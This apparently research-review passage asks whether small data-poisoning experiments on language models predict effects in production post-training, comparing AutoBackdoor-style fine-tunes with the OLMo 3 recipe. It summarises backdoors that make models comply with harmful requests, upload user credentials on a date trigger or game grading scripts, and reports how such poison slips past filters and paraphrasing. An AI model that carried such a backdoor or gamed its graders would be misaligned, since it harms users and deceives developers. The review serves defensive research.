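# How well small poisoning experiments predict what happens in production post-training

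## How do poisoning experiments differ from real training?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker writes or alters some of a model's training examples to make the trained model behave in a way the attacker chose. Researchers have carried out many such attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to learn how few bad examples are enough. Most of these tests use a small model, a small dataset and a single short training run. Companies train the models people use every day on far more data and in several stages, so it is not obvious that the small-scale results hold for those models.

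### The stages of post-training

Language models are first trained to predict text. This phase, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant and may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant or into an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks.

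Training is a series of gradient steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates which way to move each weight to improve the model's output on that batch, and moves it slightly. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. Each stage of post-training starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, that an earlier stage produced.

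Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a base model on prompts paired with example answers written by people or other models. Training raises the probability of those answers, and the resulting model follows instructions in the style of the examples.

Preference tuning starts with that model and a set of prompts, each with two answers, one of which a person or program has marked as better. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe the two common routes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The longer route first trains a separate reward model on the pairs so that it can score any answer. The language model then writes answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm shifts it towards high-scoring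 ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

Safety training is any later stage meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or behave harmlessly, whatever method it uses. A developer may do this with SFT examples in which the answer is a refusal, or with preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer.

In task-reward reinforcement learning (RL), the dataset contains prompts and a way to check the answers, such as the correct solution to a maths problem or tests for a computer program. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model doesn't imitate example answers at this stage, so an attacker would have to tamper with the prompts or the checks.

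### What a poisoning test measures

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has written or altered to change the model's behaviour. Clean data is training data that the attacker has not touched. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a whole context. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, a backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary testing.

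The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's target behaviour. Researchers also run the test without the trigger, because a model that showed the behaviour on every input would score 100% too. For example, Sanderson and colleagues taught models to comply with harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. After SFT, the ASR was above 90% with the phrase and near zero without it. Many researchers also check that the model still answers ordinary questions as well as before. Where clean training follows the attack, they measure persistence, which is how much of the ASR remains afterwards.

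The amount of poison should be specified more carefully than it usually is. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples. The poison rate is their share of some dataset, and it can vary greatly with the dataset chosen. In the test just described, the researchers poisoned 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples. That was 90 examples, or about 0.4% of the full SFT set of 24,500. An exposure is one use of one poisoned example in a gradient step, so an example used once in each of three epochs gives three exposures.

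### A typical experiment

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language-model agent to write the trigger and the poisoned examples, which earlier researchers had mostly written by hand. They copied their training settings from BackdoorLLM, an existing benchmark of backdoor attacks, so the study is a good example of typical training in poisoning experiments.

They started with the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which their makers had already post-trained. (8B means 8 billion weights.) They drew 1,000 clean examples at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and mixed in 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones. They call these amounts 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. These are percentages of the 1,000 clean examples, so 200 poisoned examples make up about 17% of the training data.

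In one task, the backdoored model was supposed to recommend McDonald's whenever a prompt contained the phrase "fast food". In another, it was supposed to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. Fine-tuning ran for three epochs with two examples per step and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

The test used 50 new prompts containing the trigger. An answer counted as a success if the target appeared in it, and a GPT model judged unclear cases. Each model also answered general questions from MT-Bench, a public set of chat prompts, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

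With 10 poisoned examples, the recommendation attack reached an attack success rate of 61% on Llama, 46% on Mistral and 31% on Qwen. With 200, it reached 94% to 96% on all three. For the false claim about AI, 200 examples gave a success rate of 98% on Llama and 100% on Mistral, but only 63% on Qwen. The MT-Bench grades stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 throughout.

These figures need some caution, especially at the low end. With only fifty prompts, one answer moves the ASR by two points. An untouched model would probably name McDonald's in some answers about fast food anyway, and the main results tables give no such baseline, so the poison may not account for all of the 61%. The MT-Bench grades show that the models still answer well in general, but not whether a poisoned model has begun to push McDonald's without the trigger. Counting the target behaviour on untriggered prompts would show this directly.

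The whole attack, from inventing the trigger to the end of training, took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost around thirty cents in computing time. Experiments are this small in large part because a university group can afford to run hundreds of them.

Li and colleagues also uploaded their poisoned sets to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where 100 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 98% on GPT-4o-mini. Although GPT-4o-mini is a commercial model, they trained it as a customer would, with a short run on a small private dataset, starting from a finished assistant. The experiment is close to realistic for such a customer, but the developer's own post-training is a different process.

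### A large recipe with published numbers

Few developers describe production post-training in enough detail to compare it with poisoning experiments. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that large developers typically disclose neither their pretraining nor their post-training datasets. Their examples include both models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama, and models available only through an interface, such as GPT. The training recipes for the leading closed models are also largely unpublished.

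Open projects are the best available stand-in for production post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, described in *Olmo 3*, a report led by the Allen Institute for AI. The Think models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, are trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL.

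The SFT set for the 7B Think model has 2,268,468 examples from 16 sources. About 42% are mathematics and science, 30% programming, 20% chat and instruction-following, and 4% each safety and multilingual. Some sources are public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, which contributes 83,054 prompts. Other AI models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The team removed incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests and answers that broke the prompt's instructions. Many prompts appear more than once with different answers, up to 16 times in the mathematics data, so the number of distinct prompts is well below 2.27 million. Training ran for two epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, with about a million tokens per step.

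DPO came next, with one epoch on 150,000 pairs (200,000 for the 32B model). The preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B, and nobody judged the pairs individually. The principle was that the model learns from a clear gap in quality between the two answers. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁸, about 600 times lower than in SFT.

The RL stage used 104,869 prompts, with 30,186 each for mathematics and instruction-following, 23,110 for programming and 21,387 for general chat. Programs check responses to the first three kinds. Another language model scores chat responses between 0 and 1, so this stage is mostly task-reward RL.

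OLMo 3 has no separate safety stage. Its safety data is part of the other datasets, making up 89,642 of the SFT examples and 11,881 of the 200,000 preference pairs in the full DPO mix. The RL prompts contain no safety category. Safety examples are mixed into the same batches as algebra and Python, so a question such as "does the backdoor survive safety training?" doesn't correspond to any single stage of this recipe.

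The family also includes Instruct models, which answer without the long reasoning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), their SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples, followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs and then RL. Poison in the Think SFT data would have to survive another full SFT stage to reach users of the Instruct model. Re-runs of the recipe do not always include the Think SFT. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting what data a model was trained on, used the same Instruct data but started SFT directly from the 7B base model.

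Nobody repeats such a recipe a hundred times with different poison because it takes too much compute. For SFT of the 32B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which used roughly 37,000 GPU-hours. An AutoBackdoor fine-tune uses about a tenth of one GPU-hour. The OLMo team also lacked the compute to test every choice at full size, so they developed the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the 32B model.

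OLMo 3 is a stand-in for commercial post-training. Its models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and they are trained heavily on the outputs of other developers' models. Commercial post-training may also differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. OLMo 3 still shows the order of magnitude at which serious post-training runs.

### The two side by side

| Recipe choice | AutoBackdoor fine-tune | OLMo 3 Think 7B |
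|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 8 billion weights | 7 billion weights (the larger version has 32 billion) |
| Clean data | 1,000 examples from one source | 2,268,468 SFT examples from 16 sources; 150,000 preference pairs; 104,869 RL prompts |
| Epochs and learning rate | 3 epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁴ | SFT: 2 epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁵; DPO: 1 epoch at 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
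| Starting checkpoint | A finished assistant | A base model |
| Number of stages | One, with nothing after it | Three: SFT, DPO, RL |
| Poison rate | 1% to 20% of the 1,000 clean examples (10 to 200 examples) | No deliberate poison; 10 to 200 examples would be 0.0004% to 0.009% of the SFT set |

The two setups use models of the same size, and the learning rate for SFT is only twice as high in the small test. That factor of two is hard to interpret because the small test uses LoRA, which changes different weights, and a step on two examples is much noisier than a step on a million tokens. The larger differences are in the amount of clean data and in what happens before and after the poisoned stage. AutoBackdoor adds its poison last, to a model that has already learned to be an assistant, and measures the effect immediately. Poison in OLMo 3's SFT data would arrive while the model was still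 learning to answer, and DPO and RL would follow before anyone used the model.

The same number of poisoned examples appears in a much smaller share of training steps when the dataset is much larger. An AutoBackdoor run with 200 poisoned examples has 1,800 gradient steps, and about three in ten contain at least one poisoned example. In OLMo 3's SFT set, the same 200 examples would be seen at most 400 times over two epochs, spread across more than 45,000 steps. Fewer than one step in a hundred would contain any poison, and the batches in those steps would also contain a great deal of clean text.

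Small poisoning experiments could overstate or understate the danger in production. He and colleagues lean toward the first view. They argue that attackers rarely control the data, that developers clean it, and that later stages with other data and objectives can dilute or overwrite what an earlier stage taught. Sanderson and colleagues argue that an attacker, or several, may poison more than one stage, in which case testing each stage alone can make the whole pipeline look safer than it is. The table's last row is also ambiguous. Two hundred examples look negligible as a share of 2.27 million, but the share may be the wrong measure, because several experiments find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate.

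The two columns differ in nearly every row, so comparing their results can't show which difference was responsible for a gap between them. That takes experiments that change one recipe choice and hold the rest fixed. For each choice, they have to establish whether it changes the attack success rate and, if so, whether the usual small test overstates or understates what an attacker could do to a model in production.

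## Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Suppose an attacker can plant a backdoor by putting 50 poisoned examples into a fine-tuning set of 1,000. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned examples, the attacker would need to poison 5% of a larger set too, which is more than 113,000 examples in OLMo 3's SFT set of 2,268,468. If it depends on the number, 50 would still be enough. One dishonest contractor could supply 50 examples but hardly 113,000, so a production model would be much easier to attack if the number is what matters.

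### Changing the amount of clean data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the same numbers of poisoned examples in different amounts of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, most of them harmless instructions. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. Each run lasted one epoch, with 32 examples per step and the poisoned examples shuffled evenly through the data. They reported the median of five runs per setting.

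The amount of clean data had very little effect on the attack success rate. The researchers fitted an equation to the Llama runs, in which n is the size of the dataset and k the poison count:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

According to this equation, the ASR reaches 50% with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000, so the poison rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. For any target ASR, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

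The equation is only a rough guide to the ASR itself. Its predictions can never exceed 86%, yet one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. (The same model refused every harmful request that had no trigger, and 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger.) The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data.

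When GPT-3.5-turbo was trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the amount of clean data again made little difference to the harmful-request backdoor, although GPT-3.5 needed more poison than Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models, so the reason is unclear. A second backdoor made the model answer in German when it saw the trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

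That range is wide, and the team could do only one run for most settings at 100,000 examples. They could easily have missed a need for 20 extra examples, but they would have detected a proportional rule, under which 50 examples in the smallest set would have become 5,000 in the largest.

The same team found a similar pattern in pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

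The same number of poisoned documents did not have exactly the same effect on models of different sizes. In Anthropic's charts of the same runs, with 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) by about 240 in the smallest model at the end of training and by 400 or more in the others. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text, so the attack succeeded in all four models. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across the models.

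### Why clean data need not dilute the poison

Training uses every example once per epoch, so k poisoned examples produce Ek exposures over E epochs, however much clean data surrounds them. Those exposures may fall in separate gradient steps or bunch together in a few. With N examples in total and B examples per batch, training takes EN/B steps. A randomly chosen example is clean with probability 1 − k/N, so a whole batch is clean with probability of about (1 − k/N)^B. The expected number of steps that contain poison is therefore:

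(EN/B) × (1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

When poison is rare, the second factor is close to Bk/N, so N and B cancel, leaving about Ek. Adding clean data makes each step less likely to contain poison, but it adds steps in the same proportion.

In one epoch with 32 examples per batch, a set of 52,000 examples, the size of the full Alpaca set, takes 1,625 steps. If 50 of those examples are poisoned, about 49 steps contain poison. A set of 1,000,000 takes 31,250 steps, and with 50 poisoned examples, almost exactly 50 steps contain poison. The share of poisoned steps falls from 3% to 0.16%, but the model still trains on the same 50 poisoned examples.

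The approximation fails when poison makes up a large share of the data. If 500 of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the average batch contains 16 of them, and the poison reaches only about 31 steps before the run ends. The same 500 examples in a set of 1,000,000 would reach about 496 steps. If the number of steps that include poison matters, a small test with a high poison rate understates what the same number of examples could do in a large dataset.

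Souly and colleagues have some evidence that the density of poison within each batch matters. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from its halfway point, with poison making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. At the higher densities, the model had to see more poisoned examples before the attack worked. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison to learn the behaviour. Their Llama runs don't fit this neatly. Fifty poisoned examples would give only 25 steps containing poison in a set of 1,000, against almost 50 in a set of 100,000, yet the attack did not need more poisoned examples in the smaller set.

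The formula gives only the number of times the model trains on a poisoned example. The effect of each time depends on the rest of the recipe, including the learning rate and batch size. Training normally averages over the examples in a batch, so a single poisoned example contributes less to a step when the batch is larger. The clean steps in between could also undo some of what the model has learned from the poison.

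Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters probably depends on what the clean data is about. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model of pretraining in which each training sample lands at random on one of many coordinates, which stand for separate things to learn. With about as many coordinates as samples, most coordinates receive no poison and a few receive one poisoned sample. With far more samples than coordinates, each coordinate receives many clean and many poisoned samples, in a mixture close to the overall poison rate. A trigger that never occurs in clean data seems closer to the first case, since no clean example teaches the model anything about it. This analogy from a toy model of pretraining doesn't prove that fine-tuning works the same way.

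### Converting rates into counts

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a poison rate is only useful when readers can convert it to a number of examples. Sanderson and colleagues report a rate of 2%, which is 90 examples, while AutoBackdoor's 1% is 10. That is nine times as many examples at twice the rate, because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes.

| Experiment and stated amount | What the percentage refers to | Poison count | Share of the whole training set | Share if added to OLMo 3's SFT set |
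|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBackdoor, 1% | 1,000 clean examples | 10 | 1.0% | 0.0004% |
| AutoBackdoor, 20% | 1,000 clean examples | 200 | 17% | 0.009% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 0.5% | 4,500 refusal examples | 22 or 23 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2% | 4,500 refusal examples | 90 | 0.37% | 0.004% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answering in German | All 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% | 0.002% to 0.004% |

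Percentages from different stages are even harder to compare. Sanderson and colleagues report a total budget of 1.5%, which adds 0.5% of the refusal examples in SFT to 1% of the pairs in a separate preference dataset. To work out how many examples the attacker had to write, a reader would need the size of both sets.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't show how many times the model trains on each one. AutoBackdoor's 10 examples gave 30 exposures over three epochs, while 10 examples in one of the Llama runs above would have given only 10.

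### What the experiments held fixed

In the harmful-request tests, Souly and colleagues included one clean refusal for every poisoned example, at every dataset size. They grew the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples by adding harmless instructions, so poison always made up half of the examples that dealt with harmful requests. These runs are good evidence that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but they don't show what would happen if the developer added more refusals.

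Two other results give some evidence that an attack can survive many clean examples of the behaviour it is meant to override. Sanderson and colleagues used 49 clean refusals for every poisoned example, and the ASR after SFT was still above 90%. In the German backdoor experiment, the clean examples were all English questions with English answers, which is the behaviour the attacker wanted to override, and a hundred times more of them did not prevent the attack. Production data may be much more lopsided, though. OLMo 3's SFT set has 89,642 safety examples, which would outnumber 50 poisoned ones by almost 1,800 to 1.

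A second group, Tan, Huang and Li (2025), found a similar threshold with a less obvious attack in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Their poisoned examples contained no harmful answers. The model learned to reply to triggered harmful requests with the single word "Sure", and the researchers tested whether it would go on to give a harmful answer to new requests. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights for one epoch on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned.

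The attack success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, and this threshold was roughly the same across dataset sizes and both models. For the smaller model, the success rate levelled off at around 80% with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it. However, Tan and colleagues did not design their test independently, since they matched each poisoned example with a refusal, as Souly and colleagues had done. They also varied the amount of clean data only tenfold.

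Their other results show that 50 examples are not always enough. GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 examples, but it almost always stopped there, so the attack success rate was close to zero. When the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data, including those answered with refusals, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably. Even then, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to only about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. So even if the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows, it can be three times as high for a different set of poisoned examples.

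Adding clean data did make the backdoor more precise. With the same number of poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 15% of requests without the trigger when the training set had 1,000 examples, and to almost none when it had 2,500. That precision would make the backdoor harder for a developer to notice.

These behaviours are all simple: gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request the model would normally refuse. An attacker might want something more complicated, such as an agent that takes a harmful action only in a particular situation. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pretraining result holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights.

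Clean training after the poison is a more serious problem for the attacker. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of a Llama run and followed it with harmless data, the ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also further fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. About 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30%.

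This doesn't contradict the results with shuffled data. In a shuffled set of 100,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones, the last poisoned example comes on average about 2,000 examples before the end, so the model has little time to forget it. If the poison were in OLMo 3's SFT data, the model would still go through DPO and RL afterward. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether backdoors would persist through realistic post-training.

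## Does a varied mix of clean data weaken poisoning?

When Souly and colleagues enlarged their Llama datasets, they added more clean data of the same kind, because all the harmless instructions came from one existing collection. They note that the earlier post-training studies they reviewed had not examined how results change with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. A production dataset contains code, mathematics, long conversations, tool use and many refusals, and some of these might affect a backdoor in ways that more harmless instructions do not.

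### How clean examples could interfere

Suppose the poison teaches a model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a certain phrase. If the clean data includes refusals of the same requests without the phrase, the model can fit both sets of examples by complying only when the phrase appears. The refusals may therefore make the backdoor more precise without making it weaker.

Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger are a more direct obstacle to poisoning. One AutoBackdoor trigger was "fast food", and a large collection of real conversations would include many questions about fast food with ordinary answers. The model can't fully fit both those answers and the poisoned ones. An invented phrase would avoid this conflict because it wouldn't appear in the clean data.

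Clean data from unrelated tasks could weaken the poison without contradicting it. A model has a limited number of weights, so training on algebra or Python may overwrite some of what the poisoned examples changed. In the Llama runs, though, adding harmless instructions had almost no effect.

### What a single-source dataset leaves out

Many poisoning experiments take their clean data from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) includes sample rows with requests for three tips for staying healthy, the structure of an atom, and the reason 4/16 equals 1/4. Another row has a question about a difficult decision, answered with an invented story about managing a construction project. Other prompts are requests for a one-line database query or a loop that prints "Hello World".

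Alpaca covers many topics, but nearly every example is one request and one fairly short answer. It has no tool calls, long conversations or long chains of reasoning, and no systematic set of refusals of harmful requests. A training mixture for an agent is quite different. The command-line agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) learned from general instructions, reasoning, examples of terminal use, and safety answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. Every model in that study went through the same clean post-training, so the results don't show what effect the mixture had.

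A narrow dataset can make an attack look easier than it would be with more varied data. A random sample of 1,000 Alpaca rows will contain few or no questions about fast food, so hardly any clean examples counteract the poisoned ones.

Narrow clean data can also make poisoning easier to detect. If the poisoned examples are the only harmful requests in the data, their subject already sets them apart, so the model may learn to comply with harmful requests in general, even without the trigger, which a developer would notice. A few harmful requests are also easier for someone reading the data to find among grammar exercises than among the many safety examples in OLMo 3's SFT set.

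### Experiments that change only the clean data

The most direct test comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which kept the poisoned examples the same and changed the clean ones. The poison was 194 small tasks in which the assistant games the grading rule, for instance by filling a definition with keywords. Each came with a trigger, a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) telling the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The other 776 examples were clean. The researchers asked the trained Qwen3-8B models unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to human interests.

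| Clean data | Misaligned answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| The model's own honest answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |
| None (all 970 examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

The untrained model scored 4.3%, and choosing each run's worst epoch raised the rates slightly, so the differences in the lower rows may be noise. The top row is well above them. Clean data that closely resembled the poisoned tasks strengthened the backdoor, but mathematics data did not.

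The same team found larger effects when they trained models to name birds. The 200 poisoned examples gave obsolete 19th-century bird names to a user called Michael, and 4,800 clean examples gave other users current names. The trained models often answered Michael's questions on any subject as if they were living in the 19th century. A judge model found this persona in 60% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael when the clean examples used the modern names of the same birds, and in about 40% when they named other birds. In separate runs with general instructions as the clean data, it found the persona in at most 0.5% of answers. The judge was lenient, and a human check of another model's answers confirmed a coherent persona in only about half of those the judge had flagged.

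A third experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. A model told to speak German wrote lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and the researchers trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. That copy never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German. The extra training steps don't explain this, since training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced German answers 0% of the time.

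Unrelated data weakened this backdoor. With 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean ones, the German rate was 34%. Replacing half of the clean lists with Alpaca prompts lowered it to 28% or 10%, depending on who wrote the Alpaca answers, and replacing all of them lowered it to zero. It's unclear from these runs whether the Alpaca prompts interfered with the poison or the model had too few clean lists to learn from, because each added prompt replaced a clean list.

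Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait, and it mostly attributes the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. The fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is:

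L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched data. The constants a and c represent how strongly the original model resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matched clean examples. If only 1,000 of those 100,000 matched and the rest were unrelated, L would be 0.37. A broad mixture might therefore bring out a backdoor even if only a small part of it resembled the poison. But the formula is a hypothesis, and it does not predict that very large amounts of poison can work without clean data, as they did with another model, Gemma-3-4b.

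These attacks are unusual because the poisoned answers don't openly show the final behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack whose poisoned answers do. The poisoned conversations taught an agent to upload the user's credentials when the system date was 2026, and the benign ones were copies with an earlier date and no upload. In 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate never reached 90% with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

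The backdoor stayed hidden better when benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones. Among runs that reached 90%, 31 of the 36 with this balance made the upload on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of the 27 where poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones. But no benign conversation had a 2026 date, whereas many in a real dataset collected in 2026 would. The experiments therefore didn't test whether the attack still works when benign examples also contain its trigger.

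Clean datasets don't necessarily confine the poison to its own task either. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples over five of them. The poison taught the models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. On thirteen unseen datasets, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all negative texts about James Bond as positive. All the datasets concerned sentiment or offensive language, though, so the mixture was much narrower than a production one.

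### When the poison has no trigger

*Phantom Transfer* gives the clearest case of clean data weakening an attack. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher model (Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1) to love a target such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan and to answer Alpaca prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer in which a word filter or a judge model found a trace of the target, which left what looked like ordinary short answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on these datasets for two epochs and asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president". Even after they removed a random tenth of the data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time and Catholicism 64%. Models trained on clean concise answers almost never named the target.

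By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned. When the team mixed clean examples into the Catholicism data for Gemma-3, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Poisoning worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. They compared only two dataset sizes, so this pattern may not hold over a wider range.

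The basic attack has no trigger, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The model sees similar prompts with either subtly biased or neutral answers, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, so it probably learns a compromise that depends on their proportions. With a trigger, it can learn both behaviours and keep them separate. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal-learning result consistent with this explanation, where the trait nearly disappeared once 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

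A poisoned set the size of Alpaca would make up about 2% of OLMo 3's SFT data. The other 98% is mostly mathematics, code and science, so it is unknown whether it would weaken the bias as much as clean Alpaca answers do.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the clean data across a full production-style mixture, such as that of OLMo 3 or Tülu, an earlier open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute. Outside researchers could run this experiment because the data is public. They might add the same 100 triggered examples to each of four sets of 100,000 clean examples: Alpaca-style instructions, the full mixture, the mixture without refusals, and the mixture with added harmless uses of the trigger.

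The design would need to account for answer length. A long reasoning answer contains far more tokens than an Alpaca answer, so changing the mixture can also change how much text shares a batch with the poison. Each setting would also need several runs. In one *SilentCall* setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

### Curation before training

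Small tests usually put the poison straight into the training file, whereas developers clean their data first. The poison count in a small test is therefore the number of examples that reached training, and a real attacker might have to submit more to get that many through.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it would weaken an attack that repeats one example many times but do little against varied examples. In the number-list experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on a single pass through 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones, and it still answered Michael in German 84% of the time.

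Quality filters such as OLMo 3's mostly target bad answers, so a correct, well-written poisoned answer would pass them. Filters designed to detect poison do better against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested one filter that looks for unusually frequent words and another that uses a judge model, and each caught every example of a known attack with an odd trigger word. On the *Phantom Transfer* data, neither filter removed more than 6% of the examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Wan and colleagues removed the examples that their model predicted least well, which eliminated many poisoned examples but also a moderate amount of clean data.

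Developers often have a model write new answers, as the OLMo 3 team did. If the poison lies in a harmful answer, a well-behaved model would probably replace it with a refusal. The prompt containing the trigger would then become a clean example that works against the backdoor.

Paraphrasing existing answers is less thorough than writing new ones. When GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased the *Phantom Transfer* data, the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Reagan fell from 80% to 60%, and the rate for Catholicism fell from 64% to 44%. Writing new answers leaves any poison in the prompts. Wan and colleagues built poisoned examples with correct labels and point out that these would still work if the developer supplied its own labels.

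Checking each data source separately can miss a backdoor that appears only when the sources are combined. A developer who trained a test model on the 5,000 German-teacher lists alone would have found nothing wrong.

For pretraining, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HALFLIFE, a method for measuring whether text planted on web pages survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Post-training seems to have no published equivalent, so it is hard to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would have to submit for 50 to reach the training set.

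## Do results from small models hold for larger ones?

Apart from some runs on OpenAI's commercial models, every poisoning experiment described so far used a model with 13 billion weights or fewer. Researchers choose small models because they can afford to train them many times. Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, which are probably much larger. If size affects how easily a model learns from poison, tests on small models could consistently overestimate or underestimate the effect of poisoning on production models.

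### Why size could matter either way

Larger models may be easier to poison because they learn more from each example. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, has found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. This should help an attacker whose trigger appears in only 50 examples.

Developers usually train larger models on more clean data. If the effect of poison depended on its share of the data, the same number of poisoned documents would have less effect on a larger model.

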